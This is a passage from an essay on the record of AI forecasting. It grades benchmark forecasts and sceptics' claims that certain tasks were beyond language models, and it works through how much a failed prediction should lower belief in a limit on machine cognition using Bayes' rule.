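Machine learning researchers have also erred in both directions when surveyed. Planned Obsolescence describes two surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Respondents in 2016 were too optimistic about game playing and robotics and too pessimistic about language. Respondents in mid-2022 expected that AI would need years before it could write an essay for a high school history class, but ChatGPT could do so within months.

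### Closer forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey that the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran around the end of 2024. Its 421 respondents predicted the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, analysed the answers:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
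| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. The OSWorld forecast seemed close until Epoch AI corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. Some scores jumped when OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was still open, so respondents didn't all start from the same figures.

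These respondents were an unusual group, since most had some experience in AI and the AI Digest had found them mainly through its own newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Yet even this group greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

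### Forecasts that came due in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That suggests an error of about five years, though the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models had solved three in total and no more than one each.

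A later round, in April and May 2026, asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The estimate was 1.5 hours when the round opened. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model before the round closed.

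The panel had also estimated when AI would overtake superforecasters at forecasting, as measured by a benchmark called ForecastBench. The median estimates were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the existing trend in a straight line and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. The institute has since reported that AI has probably done so, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison uses human performance from 2024. The panel was also estimating when AI would overtake superforecasters, which is a higher bar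 than matching them, so its forecasts may turn out to be closer than they look.

Some forecasters have predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. They found that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. By July 2026 they put the figure nearer 75%.

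In January 2026, Cotra forecast AI's progress on ten tasks, an easier and a harder one in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. In August, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she judged that AI was passing such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Several systems had achieved perfect scores at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. But nobody had shown an AI organising a wedding for 100 guests, and she wasn't sure that one could organise a child's birthday party.

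Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. "Slightly" may understate their error, since he estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months, up to three times as long. The most extreme public claims also tend not to be scored. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such claims, includes David Patterson's statement that there was "zero chance" of not reaching artificial general intelligence by the end of the following year.

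### Errors about speed and errors about kind

A forecaster makes an error about speed by misjudging when something will happen, and an error about kind by claiming that a certain kind of system can never do something that it then does. These studies collect forecasts of when something will happen, or how high a score will be by a given date, so almost all the errors they record are about speed.

The forecasters who expected 13% on MATH in June 2022 also expected more than 50% by June 2025. They thought contest mathematics would take machines about three years longer than it did, but they had no objection in principle to a machine doing it. Similarly, the panel's median expert expected AI to reach 33% on the hard programming problems, but not until 2030.

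Forecasters can underestimate AI progress even if they reject any limit in principle on machine thinking. In 2020 Cotra published a report known as *Bio Anchors*, which estimated how much computation it would take to train a machine with human-level abilities, partly by comparison with the brain. She then calculated when developers would have that much, and her central date was in the 2050s. The method assumes that more computation, used more efficiently, will be enough, which is roughly what believers in such a limit deny. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her premises have held up very well, but the date was about twenty years too late. Nobody can score the forecast properly until such a machine exists, but if the date does prove too late, the mistake won't have come from believing in a limit.

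Few of the experts on the institute's panel seem to believe in a limit on machines in general. In 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The question defined this roughly as a system that outperforms very good professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Anyone who agreed with Landgrebe and Smith that such a system is impossible would give a probability near zero. An expert could still believe in a narrower limit that stops today's language models but not some later design, and we can't tell from the answers how many do.

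### Why surprised forecasters are weak evidence against a divide

A table of scores doesn't record why people made their forecasts. In 2021, one person might have put the chance of a model scoring 50% on MATH within a year at 5% because he thought language models could not reason. Another might have given the same chance because she expected no company to train a model on enough mathematical text. Minerva's result counted against the first person's view of language models, while the second only had to change her mind about what companies would do.

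Where forecasters explained themselves, many of their reasons were of the second sort. Epoch AI read the explanations for the Cybench forecasts, which had been much too low, and found two reasons that don't involve a divide. Some people had neglected the existing trend. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores, since these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

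One argument from the same survey comes closer to a claim about what kinds of ability AI can have. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for biological and similar weapons to "high", and it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and as far as Epoch AI could tell, they were right. OpenAI raised the level because its rules also counted meaningful help to people with only basic training, which the forecasters had underestimated.

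Another test of the step from "forecasters were surprised" to "there is no divide" is whether people with different views of AI's long-term future differed in the accuracy of their short-term forecasts. If short-term results strongly favoured one view, its holders should have scored higher. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how much risk people saw from AI or anything else by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 scored very slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance.

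Epoch AI offers a good explanation for the second result. Someone may expect machines to take decades to match human workers because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to what matters. Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades, differs from Lifland largely on the second point. Two such people can make the same correct forecast for FrontierMath and still disagree about when machines will match human workers. Someone who believes in the divide can also think benchmarks are a poor guide, in which case a high score would not contradict their view.

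Neither comparison is a strong test, though. Most of the tournament's resolved questions were not about AI, and a person's estimate of catastrophic risk depends on much more than what machines can do. In the AI Digest survey, 90% of respondents expected machines to surpass human workers by 2040, so it included hardly anyone who firmly believed in a limit. The results show that short-term accuracy has not so far distinguished between people with very different expectations about AI, but not that people who believe in a limit forecast as well as others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends finding out who predicts near-term progress best and using this to weight longer-range forecasts. The idea is reasonable, but these results weaken the case for it, and there isn't yet evidence to support it.

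The choice of questions matters too. A forecast needs a clear outcome, and Cotra notes that tasks which are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI. Epoch AI similarly says that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research that involves millions of lines of code. These studies are therefore only weak evidence so far against a sceptic who thinks that only messy, open-ended work requires strong cognition. The revenue figures are some evidence that the systems are useful outside benchmarks, but customers pay for plenty of work that no sceptic claimed AI could not do.

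The same applies to forecasts that were too fast. If progress runs at 65% or 75% of the speed forecast in *AI 2027*, that does not suggest a barrier ahead, any more than Minerva's result suggested that there was none. The errors do show that even well-informed people have been poor judges of how hard a given task will be for a machine. Sceptics rely on this kind of judgement whenever they name a task they think requires strong cognition, so the forecasting record is a better reason to doubt their linking assumptions than to doubt the divide itself.

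## Which tasks were said to be beyond language models, and what happened?

Forecasting surveys rarely record why people expected a machine to fail, but some sceptics have named a task in print and explained why they thought machines couldn't do it. Machines have since done most of the tasks that became famous this way. How much this refutes depends on what the sceptics wrote, and several claimed less than their reputations suggest. Some said only that success would take a very long time or require general intelligence. Others predicted that models would continue to make mistakes, which they still do.

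### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds and self-reference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone. His answer, which he labelled "speculation", was no. He thought some programs might beat everyone at chess, but "they will be programs of general intelligence" and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes the passage.

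This was a task claim with no date about programs that only play chess. Its linking assumption was that beating everyone at chess requires general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. Writing after the first match, Davis already considered the prediction disproved, because Deep Blue could beat almost anyone but could only produce extraordinarily good moves and could not have said what checkmate was. He still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and finding the machine's weaknesses. A year later, this was no longer enough to win. Hofstadter later responded to Deep Blue with "so what?", as quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*.

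In 2023 Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs about the world were collapsing. He mentioned chess, Go, translation and writing poetry as things computers had come to do, one after another. But in the transcript in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he also said he had never seen a reason in principle why computers could not rival human intelligence. He had just thought it would take hundreds of years, so his main error was about speed.

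He did give up one belief about a kind of system. He had never imagined that "deep thinking" could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction, as they do in a single pass through a language model. He also applied his old theory of meaning to chatbots. In Kim's podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter*, the source of the transcript, he explains that symbols have meaning when they track things in the real world consistently over a long time. He felt that he now had to grant some meaning to what chatbots wrote, even though ChatGPT had recently offered him a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd. (Take n = 1.)

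Hofstadter still did not admire AI. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) reports his fear that accepting such text would damage society. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (2025), he told Horgan that all of today's AI still frightened him.

### Winograd schemas

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test made of paired sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The test is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in whose own example town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it.

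The test presents only one sentence of each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the nearest noun will be right half the time. Levesque and colleagues also excluded pairs whose answers could be guessed from word associations. For example, they rejected a sentence in which either a racecar or a school bus was going "so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. They thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words could change the answer in Winograd's example. A person needs background knowledge to answer, and they informally called using this knowledge "thinking".

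They considered two claims about what passing would show. The strong claim was that anything that passed would very probably be thinking in the full sense we apply to people. They preferred the weaker claim, that it would be behaving in a way we would say shows thinking if a person did it. It is hard to see how a successful machine could refute the weaker claim, because it describes the behaviour and leaves open what produces it.

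They also never said that a statistical system could not pass. They expected the most promising route to be a system with explicitly represented common-sense knowledge, but if statistical methods worked better, "so be it". But elsewhere in the paper they wrote that a system using statistics alone, with no world knowledge and nothing that simulates reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test. These positions are difficult to combine, because anyone who doubted that a successful statistical system had world knowledge could accept the result under the first and dismiss it under the second.

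At a contest in 2016 the best system scored 58%, according to the contest's web page, also called *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, and nobody won a prize. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that in May 2019 a language model with extra training on similar problems got 72.5% of a public set of 273 sentences right. By November another had reached 90.1%.

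This was not strictly a pass, because the standard in the 2012 paper was near-human accuracy, presumably close to 100%. The researchers had also posted the sentences on the web, so they may have been in the training data. But that probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because in June 2019 a model scored 89.0% on a related test whose questions came from a previously unreleased collection.

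Some people had predicted this. In February 2011 Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding unsolved. Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy remarked that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably work out how to do it. Vid Kocijan, who built the system that scored 72.5%, was a graduate student. Hofstadter was clearly right that machines would do the task, but people disagree about whether they do it without understanding, as he also predicted.

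In the 2022 paper, which they wrote with others, Davis, Morgenstern and Gary Marcus admit that it was a mistake to assume that resolving pronouns requires common sense. They had helped to defend that assumption, and their retraction is unusually direct.

### Three plus five

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) includes a claim about arithmetic that is much easier to test than its argument about meaning. In an appendix, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to complete "Three plus five equals". From five responses, they concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained on text alone.

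This is a very clear claim about kind, since it has no date and covers every system of the type, however large. It was already false when the conference that published it took place in July 2020. At the end of May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, had described GPT-3. After seeing some worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and three-digit numbers with about 80%. It was a pure language model in the relevant sense, so there is little room to dispute that the right kind of system did the task.

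In the appendix, Bender and Koller also tested GPT-2 on an emergency. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the debate, explains that one of the islanders is running from an angry bear, has grabbed some sticks, and asks for advice. Chatbots now handle requests like this sensibly. But developers have trained most of them on human feedback, and many on images, so their answers don't reliably show what a model can learn from text alone. The addition result is therefore better evidence on that question, although it tests less of what Bender and Koller cared about.

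### Marcus's questions for GPT-2

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a set of simple questions that GPT-2 had got wrong. In one, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-2 put the number of frogs at seventeen. Marcus called the model "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis", the idea that a mind can start as a blank slate and learn everything from experience. He wrote that the experiment had failed "so far" and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

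"So far" makes this a judgement about evidence, not a claim that no language model would ever count frogs. Later models got most of Marcus's published questions right. In 2022 Scott Alexander, who was arguing against Marcus, compared GPT-3 with a five-year-old on his questions. The model scored 63% and the child 73%. The comparison used only one child and a short list of questions, but it makes it harder to treat such mistakes as proof that a system has no model of the world, since the child made mistakes too.

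Alexander was answering a post in which Marcus granted that language models had become more likely to get any given example right, but argued that they still lacked "cognitive models of the world". Marcus also offered a bet that within a day of getting GPT-4, which did not exist yet, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find plenty. Users did find such failures after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Almost everyone had agreed with the prediction, so its success hardly distinguishes Marcus's view from Alexander's.

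Alexander instead gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for instance by doing better than a ten-year-old. This prediction would distinguish the two views much better, though someone will have to judge which errors are embarrassing.

### "Smart" in no new way

nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that larger language models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but would stay weak at it compared with their other abilities, and "little will come of it".

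This was a claim about how fast models would improve, though read alone it sounds like a claim about what they could ever do. nost accepted that a model which had learned every pattern in its text would have a large fraction of all human abilities, and that more computation and data might eventually produce one. Companies will pay for ten times more computation if it brings a noticeable gain in intelligence, but they can't afford a hundred successive tenfold increases for the same gain.

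The best evidence for pessimism was a comparison with BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. Given solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large did after fine-tuning. Either the extra size had added hardly any intelligence, or prompting failed to show what GPT-3 could do. nost thought prompting was a worse test than putting food at the end of a maze, because a hungry mouse has a reason to show what it knows, whereas a language model has only learned to predict how a text continues, including any mistakes its writer would make. nost wrote that no one knew which explanation was right. In November 2021 nost added a note saying that this statement was wrong, because a paper from that March had already described a better test for models of GPT-3's type. By then nost also no longer endorsed every claim in the post.

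Abstract reasoning, at least in mathematics, has since become one of the things AI systems do best. Developers achieved this partly through reinforcement learning, not just by making the models larger, so the claim has not been refuted if "larger language models" is read strictly. But the expectation that the models' reasoning would achieve little was wrong. The same post predicted that the models would have a large impact and automate routine work with language, which looks about right.

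### The object on the table

In January 2022, Yann LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no model trained on text, not even a future "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this. His claim that a kind of system can't learn a particular task therefore depends on a factual premise about what people have written down.

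Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites this as a failed prediction in *Situational Awareness* (2024), because GPT-4 could easily reason about such things roughly a year later. The prediction probably failed because its premise was too strong. People have written a great deal about cups on trays, luggage on carts and passengers on trains, and a model can combine what it learns from these even if nobody had written that exact sentence.

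Testing the exact example today would prove little, because people have discussed it so widely that the answer is now in the training data. Levesque and colleagues anticipated this problem and excluded from their strong claim anything that took hints from the text of their paper. New variations, such as a lamp on a cabinet that someone wheels across a room, would be a fairer test. LeCun's broader claim, that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world, does not depend on this example and could still be true.

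### John is too stubborn to talk to

Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in The New York Times in March 2023. One of their examples was "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They thought that programs like ChatGPT "may well" take it to mean that John won't talk to anyone. They could have checked this in a minute, and readers who soon tried the sentence on ChatGPT reported that it gave the correct reading. Because they wrote "may well", they did not firmly claim that the task was beyond language models, but they had chosen the example to show what follows from having no grasp of syntax.

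Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull made a better prediction in the article, that language models learn impossible languages just as easily as real ones. Linguists can invent such languages, which no human community could speak, for instance by including a rule that depends on counting words. Kallini and colleagues tested the prediction in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it, some with shuffled or reversed words and others with counting rules. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently. This is evidence against the prediction, at least for small models and these alterations. It does not show that the models face the same restrictions as children, since they still learned something from the altered texts.

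The article also says the predictions of machine learning systems will always be "superficial and dubious", a claim that no observation could clearly refute.

### Two public bets

In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that image generators would soon be able to combine several elements correctly. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, often muddled which object went where. The bet used five prompts, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model got every element right in at least one of ten pictures for at least three of the prompts.

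He announced in September 2022 that he had won, citing pictures from Google's Imagen, but withdrew the claim after many readers disagreed. In 2025 he announced again that he had won, with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o that matched all five prompts. His forecast was correct, though he first declared victory too early. The bet was mainly about how quickly image generators would improve, so it bears on language models only indirectly. It does test a related suspicion, that networks pick up the parts of a description without learning how they fit together.

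Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT one of his own midterm exams in January 2023 and graded it a D. He then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029. GPT-4 took an exam in March 2023 and got an A. Caplan reported the grade himself and admitted that it surprised him. One A did not settle the bet, but it came only about two months after the D, and Caplan had expected AI to need more than six years to get five As. His bet was a forecast with a deadline, and he had not argued that economics exams were beyond machines in principle.

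### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers Epoch AI keeps mostly private. When it appeared in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest problems, expected that AI would not solve them for at least several years. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% in September 2026. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

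The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections could account for part of the rise, since a model may have given right answers in 2025 that didn't match a faulty answer key. But they can't account for most of it. If Tier 4 had errors at the same rate, and the best system of 2025 had answered every faulty problem correctly, it would have scored only about 50%.

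Tao's forecast about the speed of progress failed, but nobody had derived it from a divide claim. The result matters more to anyone who thought that research-level mathematics requires strong cognition, because the problems are new and memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain it. Even so, each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that a program can check, and the test does not cover choosing a good question or explaining why a proof matters.

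### Predictions that have held so far

Marcus has argued for years that larger language models would continue to make things up in fluent prose, and they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explains part of why this happens. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score better than one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues deny that fabrication is inevitable, since a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. On their account, its persistence is evidence about how developers train and score models, and only weak support for a limit in principle.

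Models have also remained unevenly reliable. Lunt forecasts that in 2027 they will still make mistakes that a five-year-old would never make, and he gave an example in January 2026. He had asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to make a new icon match an old one with thicker lines. Claude's first answer was that the new icon's lines could not change, and it suggested altering the old icon instead. When he objected, it gave a working answer. One reader thought a person might have misread the request too, and had noticed that the little tricks that used to break GPT-3 all failed on GPT-5. Both observations can be right, because the specific errors disappear while new ones turn up in harder work. That pattern fits Marcus's expectations, but also steady improvement.

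The failures matter most in long projects. When Cotra checked her 2026 forecasts in August, she expected poor reliability and judgement to seriously hamper an AI trying to organise a whole wedding.

Weak learning after training is the most interesting open case because it comes closest to a claim about how the systems work. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once developers release it. The model can use information in its input, including notes it has written, but it does not learn from a week's work as a new employee would. Some sceptics expect this to limit the models until developers change the design.

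Cotra uses video games to test this because players have to try things and improve over hours. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps spread over months. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which she thought was not very far from a typical ten-year-old's time. But in *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game, agents using software built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and 0 of 21 two levels up, far below a top player with 50 hours of practice. The gap with human players has narrowed in Pokémon but remains wide in *Slay the Spire*, so the prediction of weak learning is still open in late 2026.

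Progress has persuaded some sceptics anyway. One researcher had suspected that much of the apparent progress came from overfitting to benchmarks. He expected this to show in METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete before those measurements reached eight hours. In early 2026, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6's score, he conceded a bet to Kokotajlo and wrote that he had underestimated how far reasoning models could scale. He still saw step-by-step decision-making, as in Pokémon, as their biggest weakness, and thought he might be changing his mind too much. He conceded before the Pokémon results of May and June.

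The table lists famous cases, not a random sample of sceptics' claims. A confident claim that fails quickly makes a better story than a dull one that turns out right, so the share of failures in the table is a poor guide to how often sceptics are wrong.

| Claim | Made | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a generally intelligent program will beat everyone at chess (Hofstadter) | 1979 | Task claim about chess-only programs | False; Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 |
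| Whatever passes the Winograd test is very probably thinking (Levesque and colleagues, strong version) | 2012 | Linking assumption | 90.1% in November 2019; two of the three original authors later withdrew the assumption that the task needs common sense |
| No pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" (Bender and Koller) | 2020 | Task claim about a kind of system | False; GPT-3, May 2020 |
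| GPT-2's errors count against learning from a blank slate (Marcus) | January 2020 | Judgement about evidence "so far" | Later models answered most of the questions; the wider claim is in dispute |
| Larger models will not be "smart" in new ways (nost) | July 2021 | Mainly about speed | Partly withdrawn in November 2021; wrong about reasoning, right about usefulness |
| No text-trained model will learn that an object moves with its table (LeCun) | January 2022 | Task claim about a kind of system | Failed by 2023 |
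| Image generators will not combine elements correctly by June 2025 (Vitor) | June 2022 | Dated forecast | False; GPT-4o, 2025 |
| Many reasoning failures will turn up within a day of access to GPT-4 (Marcus) | 2022 | Forecast | Failures were easy to find after release in March 2023 |
| No AI will get As on five of six economics exams by January 2029 (Caplan) | January 2023 | Dated forecast | First A in March 2023 |
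| ChatGPT may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull) | March 2023 | Hedged task claim | Readers reported correct answers soon afterwards |
| The hardest FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years (Tao) | November 2024 | Forecast about speed | False; 97.6% on the harder Tier 4 in September 2026 |
| Models will keep making things up (Marcus) | Repeatedly | Forecast | Has held so far |
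| Models will make mistakes a five-year-old would not (Lunt) | 2025, for 2027 | Dated forecast | Open |
| Models will learn poorly from experience after training (various) | Repeatedly | Claim about current designs | Open; mixed results in games in 2026 |

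## How much should one failed prediction lower belief in a limit?

A failed prediction should lower belief in a limit by an amount that depends largely on how confident one was beforehand that the task required strong cognition. Someone who was nearly sure of this should change their mind a lot, and much more than someone who only suspected it. Anyone who puts rough numbers on their beliefs can use probability theory to calculate the change.

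### The Duhem problem

Vera, the invented critic, could not decide by logic alone whether to give up the divide claim or her linking assumption about cryptic crosswords. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in physics. Nobody tests a hypothesis in isolation, because deriving a prediction also takes assumptions about instruments and surroundings. If the prediction fails, Duhem wrote, "there is at least one error" somewhere among the hypothesis and those assumptions (quoted in Mayo 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*). A physicist who blames one hypothesis is trusting all the others, and Duhem thought the verdict was only as justified as that trust.

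Some philosophers go further and hold that the problem of dividing the blame has no solution, so people can keep protecting a theory by blaming its auxiliary hypotheses. Gershman (2019) calls this view the Duhem–Quine thesis. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, reply that we can use these probabilities to divide the blame, even though we can't do so by logic alone.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

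Let H be the divide claim as Vera applied it to language models, and let A be her linking assumption that cryptic crosswords require strong cognition. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a result E:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

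Here P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true, and the fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Suppose a more cautious Vera gives H a probability of 0.7 and A a probability of 0.6. She treats them as independent, so learning whether one is true would not change her confidence in the other. If both are true, no language model can solve the crosswords. Otherwise, she gives a model an even chance of solving them.

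| Possibility | Before | Chance of success | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and A both true | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| H false, A true | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Both false | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two entries before it, divided by the sum of those products, 0.29. Success rules out the first row and leaves the others in their old proportions. Of the remaining rows, H is true only in the second, so its probability falls from 0.70 to 0.48. A is true only in the third, so its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.31.

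Vera's natural reply, that crosswords never required understanding, now has a 69% chance of being right. But she can't use that reply to go back to 0.70, because the divide claim is false in every case that makes up the remaining 31%. She could go back only if evidence other than the success itself established that A was false. For example, researchers might find that the model relies on a small stock of setters' conventions. If that finding settled the matter, the third row would disappear too, and H would return to exactly 0.70. A sceptic can therefore reclassify a task and keep the original view, but only with separate evidence.

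### Why earlier confidence in the test matters

The size of Vera's update follows from a simple rule. Let q be the chance of success when nothing forbids it, which was 0.5 in the example. If H is true, success is possible only when A is false, so:

P(success | H) = (1 − P(A)) × q

P(success | not H) = q

likelihood ratio = 1 − P(A)

The new odds of H are therefore the old odds times the probability that the linking assumption was false. In the example, the new odds are 2.33 × 0.4 = 0.93, or a probability of 0.48. The chance q cancels, so how likely success had seemed doesn't matter, as long as it seemed equally likely in all three cases that allow it.

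If Vera had been 95% sure that crosswords required strong cognition, she would have to multiply her odds on H by 0.05, and her probability for H would fall from 0.70 to 0.10. If she had been only 10% sure of this, it would fall only to 0.68. A critic who calls a task certain proof of understanding should therefore lower their belief in a limit much more when the prediction fails than one who offers the task as a guess.

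P(A) is how confident the person updating was in A before the result, so two sceptics can properly draw different conclusions from the same success. Hofstadter had expected brute-force methods to beat the Winograd schemas, so when they did, he had less reason to doubt the divide than someone who had trusted the test, and little reason overall. After a failed prediction, people have a motive to remember their earlier confidence as lower than it was, so what they published at the time is a better guide than their memory.

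H and A may not be independent either. Someone who believes in a divide might be more inclined to believe that a given task lies beyond it. In that case the rule still works if we replace P(A) with P(A | H), the probability that A is true if H is.

### Five failed predictions

Suppose language models do five tasks, and Vera had given each linking assumption a probability of 0.6. By the same rule, she multiplies the odds of H by the probability that all five assumptions were false. If the assumptions are independent, that probability is 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, and her probability for H falls from 0.70 to about 0.02.

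But suppose all five predictions depended on a single belief, such as that any task that requires reasoning in a person also requires it in a machine. The chance that all five are false is then 0.4, and H stays at 0.48, where the first success left it. After that success, anyone who still accepts H has to reject the shared belief, and then has no more reason than anyone else to expect machines to fail at the other four tasks.

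Even a slight suspicion that the assumptions are connected makes a large difference. If Vera thinks there is a 10% chance that they are either all true or all false, and otherwise treats them as independent, her final probability for H is 0.10 instead of 0.02. If she thinks the chance is 50%, it is 0.32.

The calculation depends on whether the sceptic had a separate reason for choosing each of the five tasks or used the same reason for all of them. Whether the successes have a common cause is a different question. One general improvement in language models might produce all five, but that affects the calculation only if such an improvement is more likely with the divide than without it.

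According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that had exposed failures of GPT-3. Most such problems seem to rest on much the same idea, that answering everyday questions takes a model of the world, so the 15 successes should probably count as closer to one or two independent ones. Treating them as tests of 15 independent assumptions, at 0.6 each, would reduce the odds of a divide by a factor of about a million, which would be a silly conclusion.

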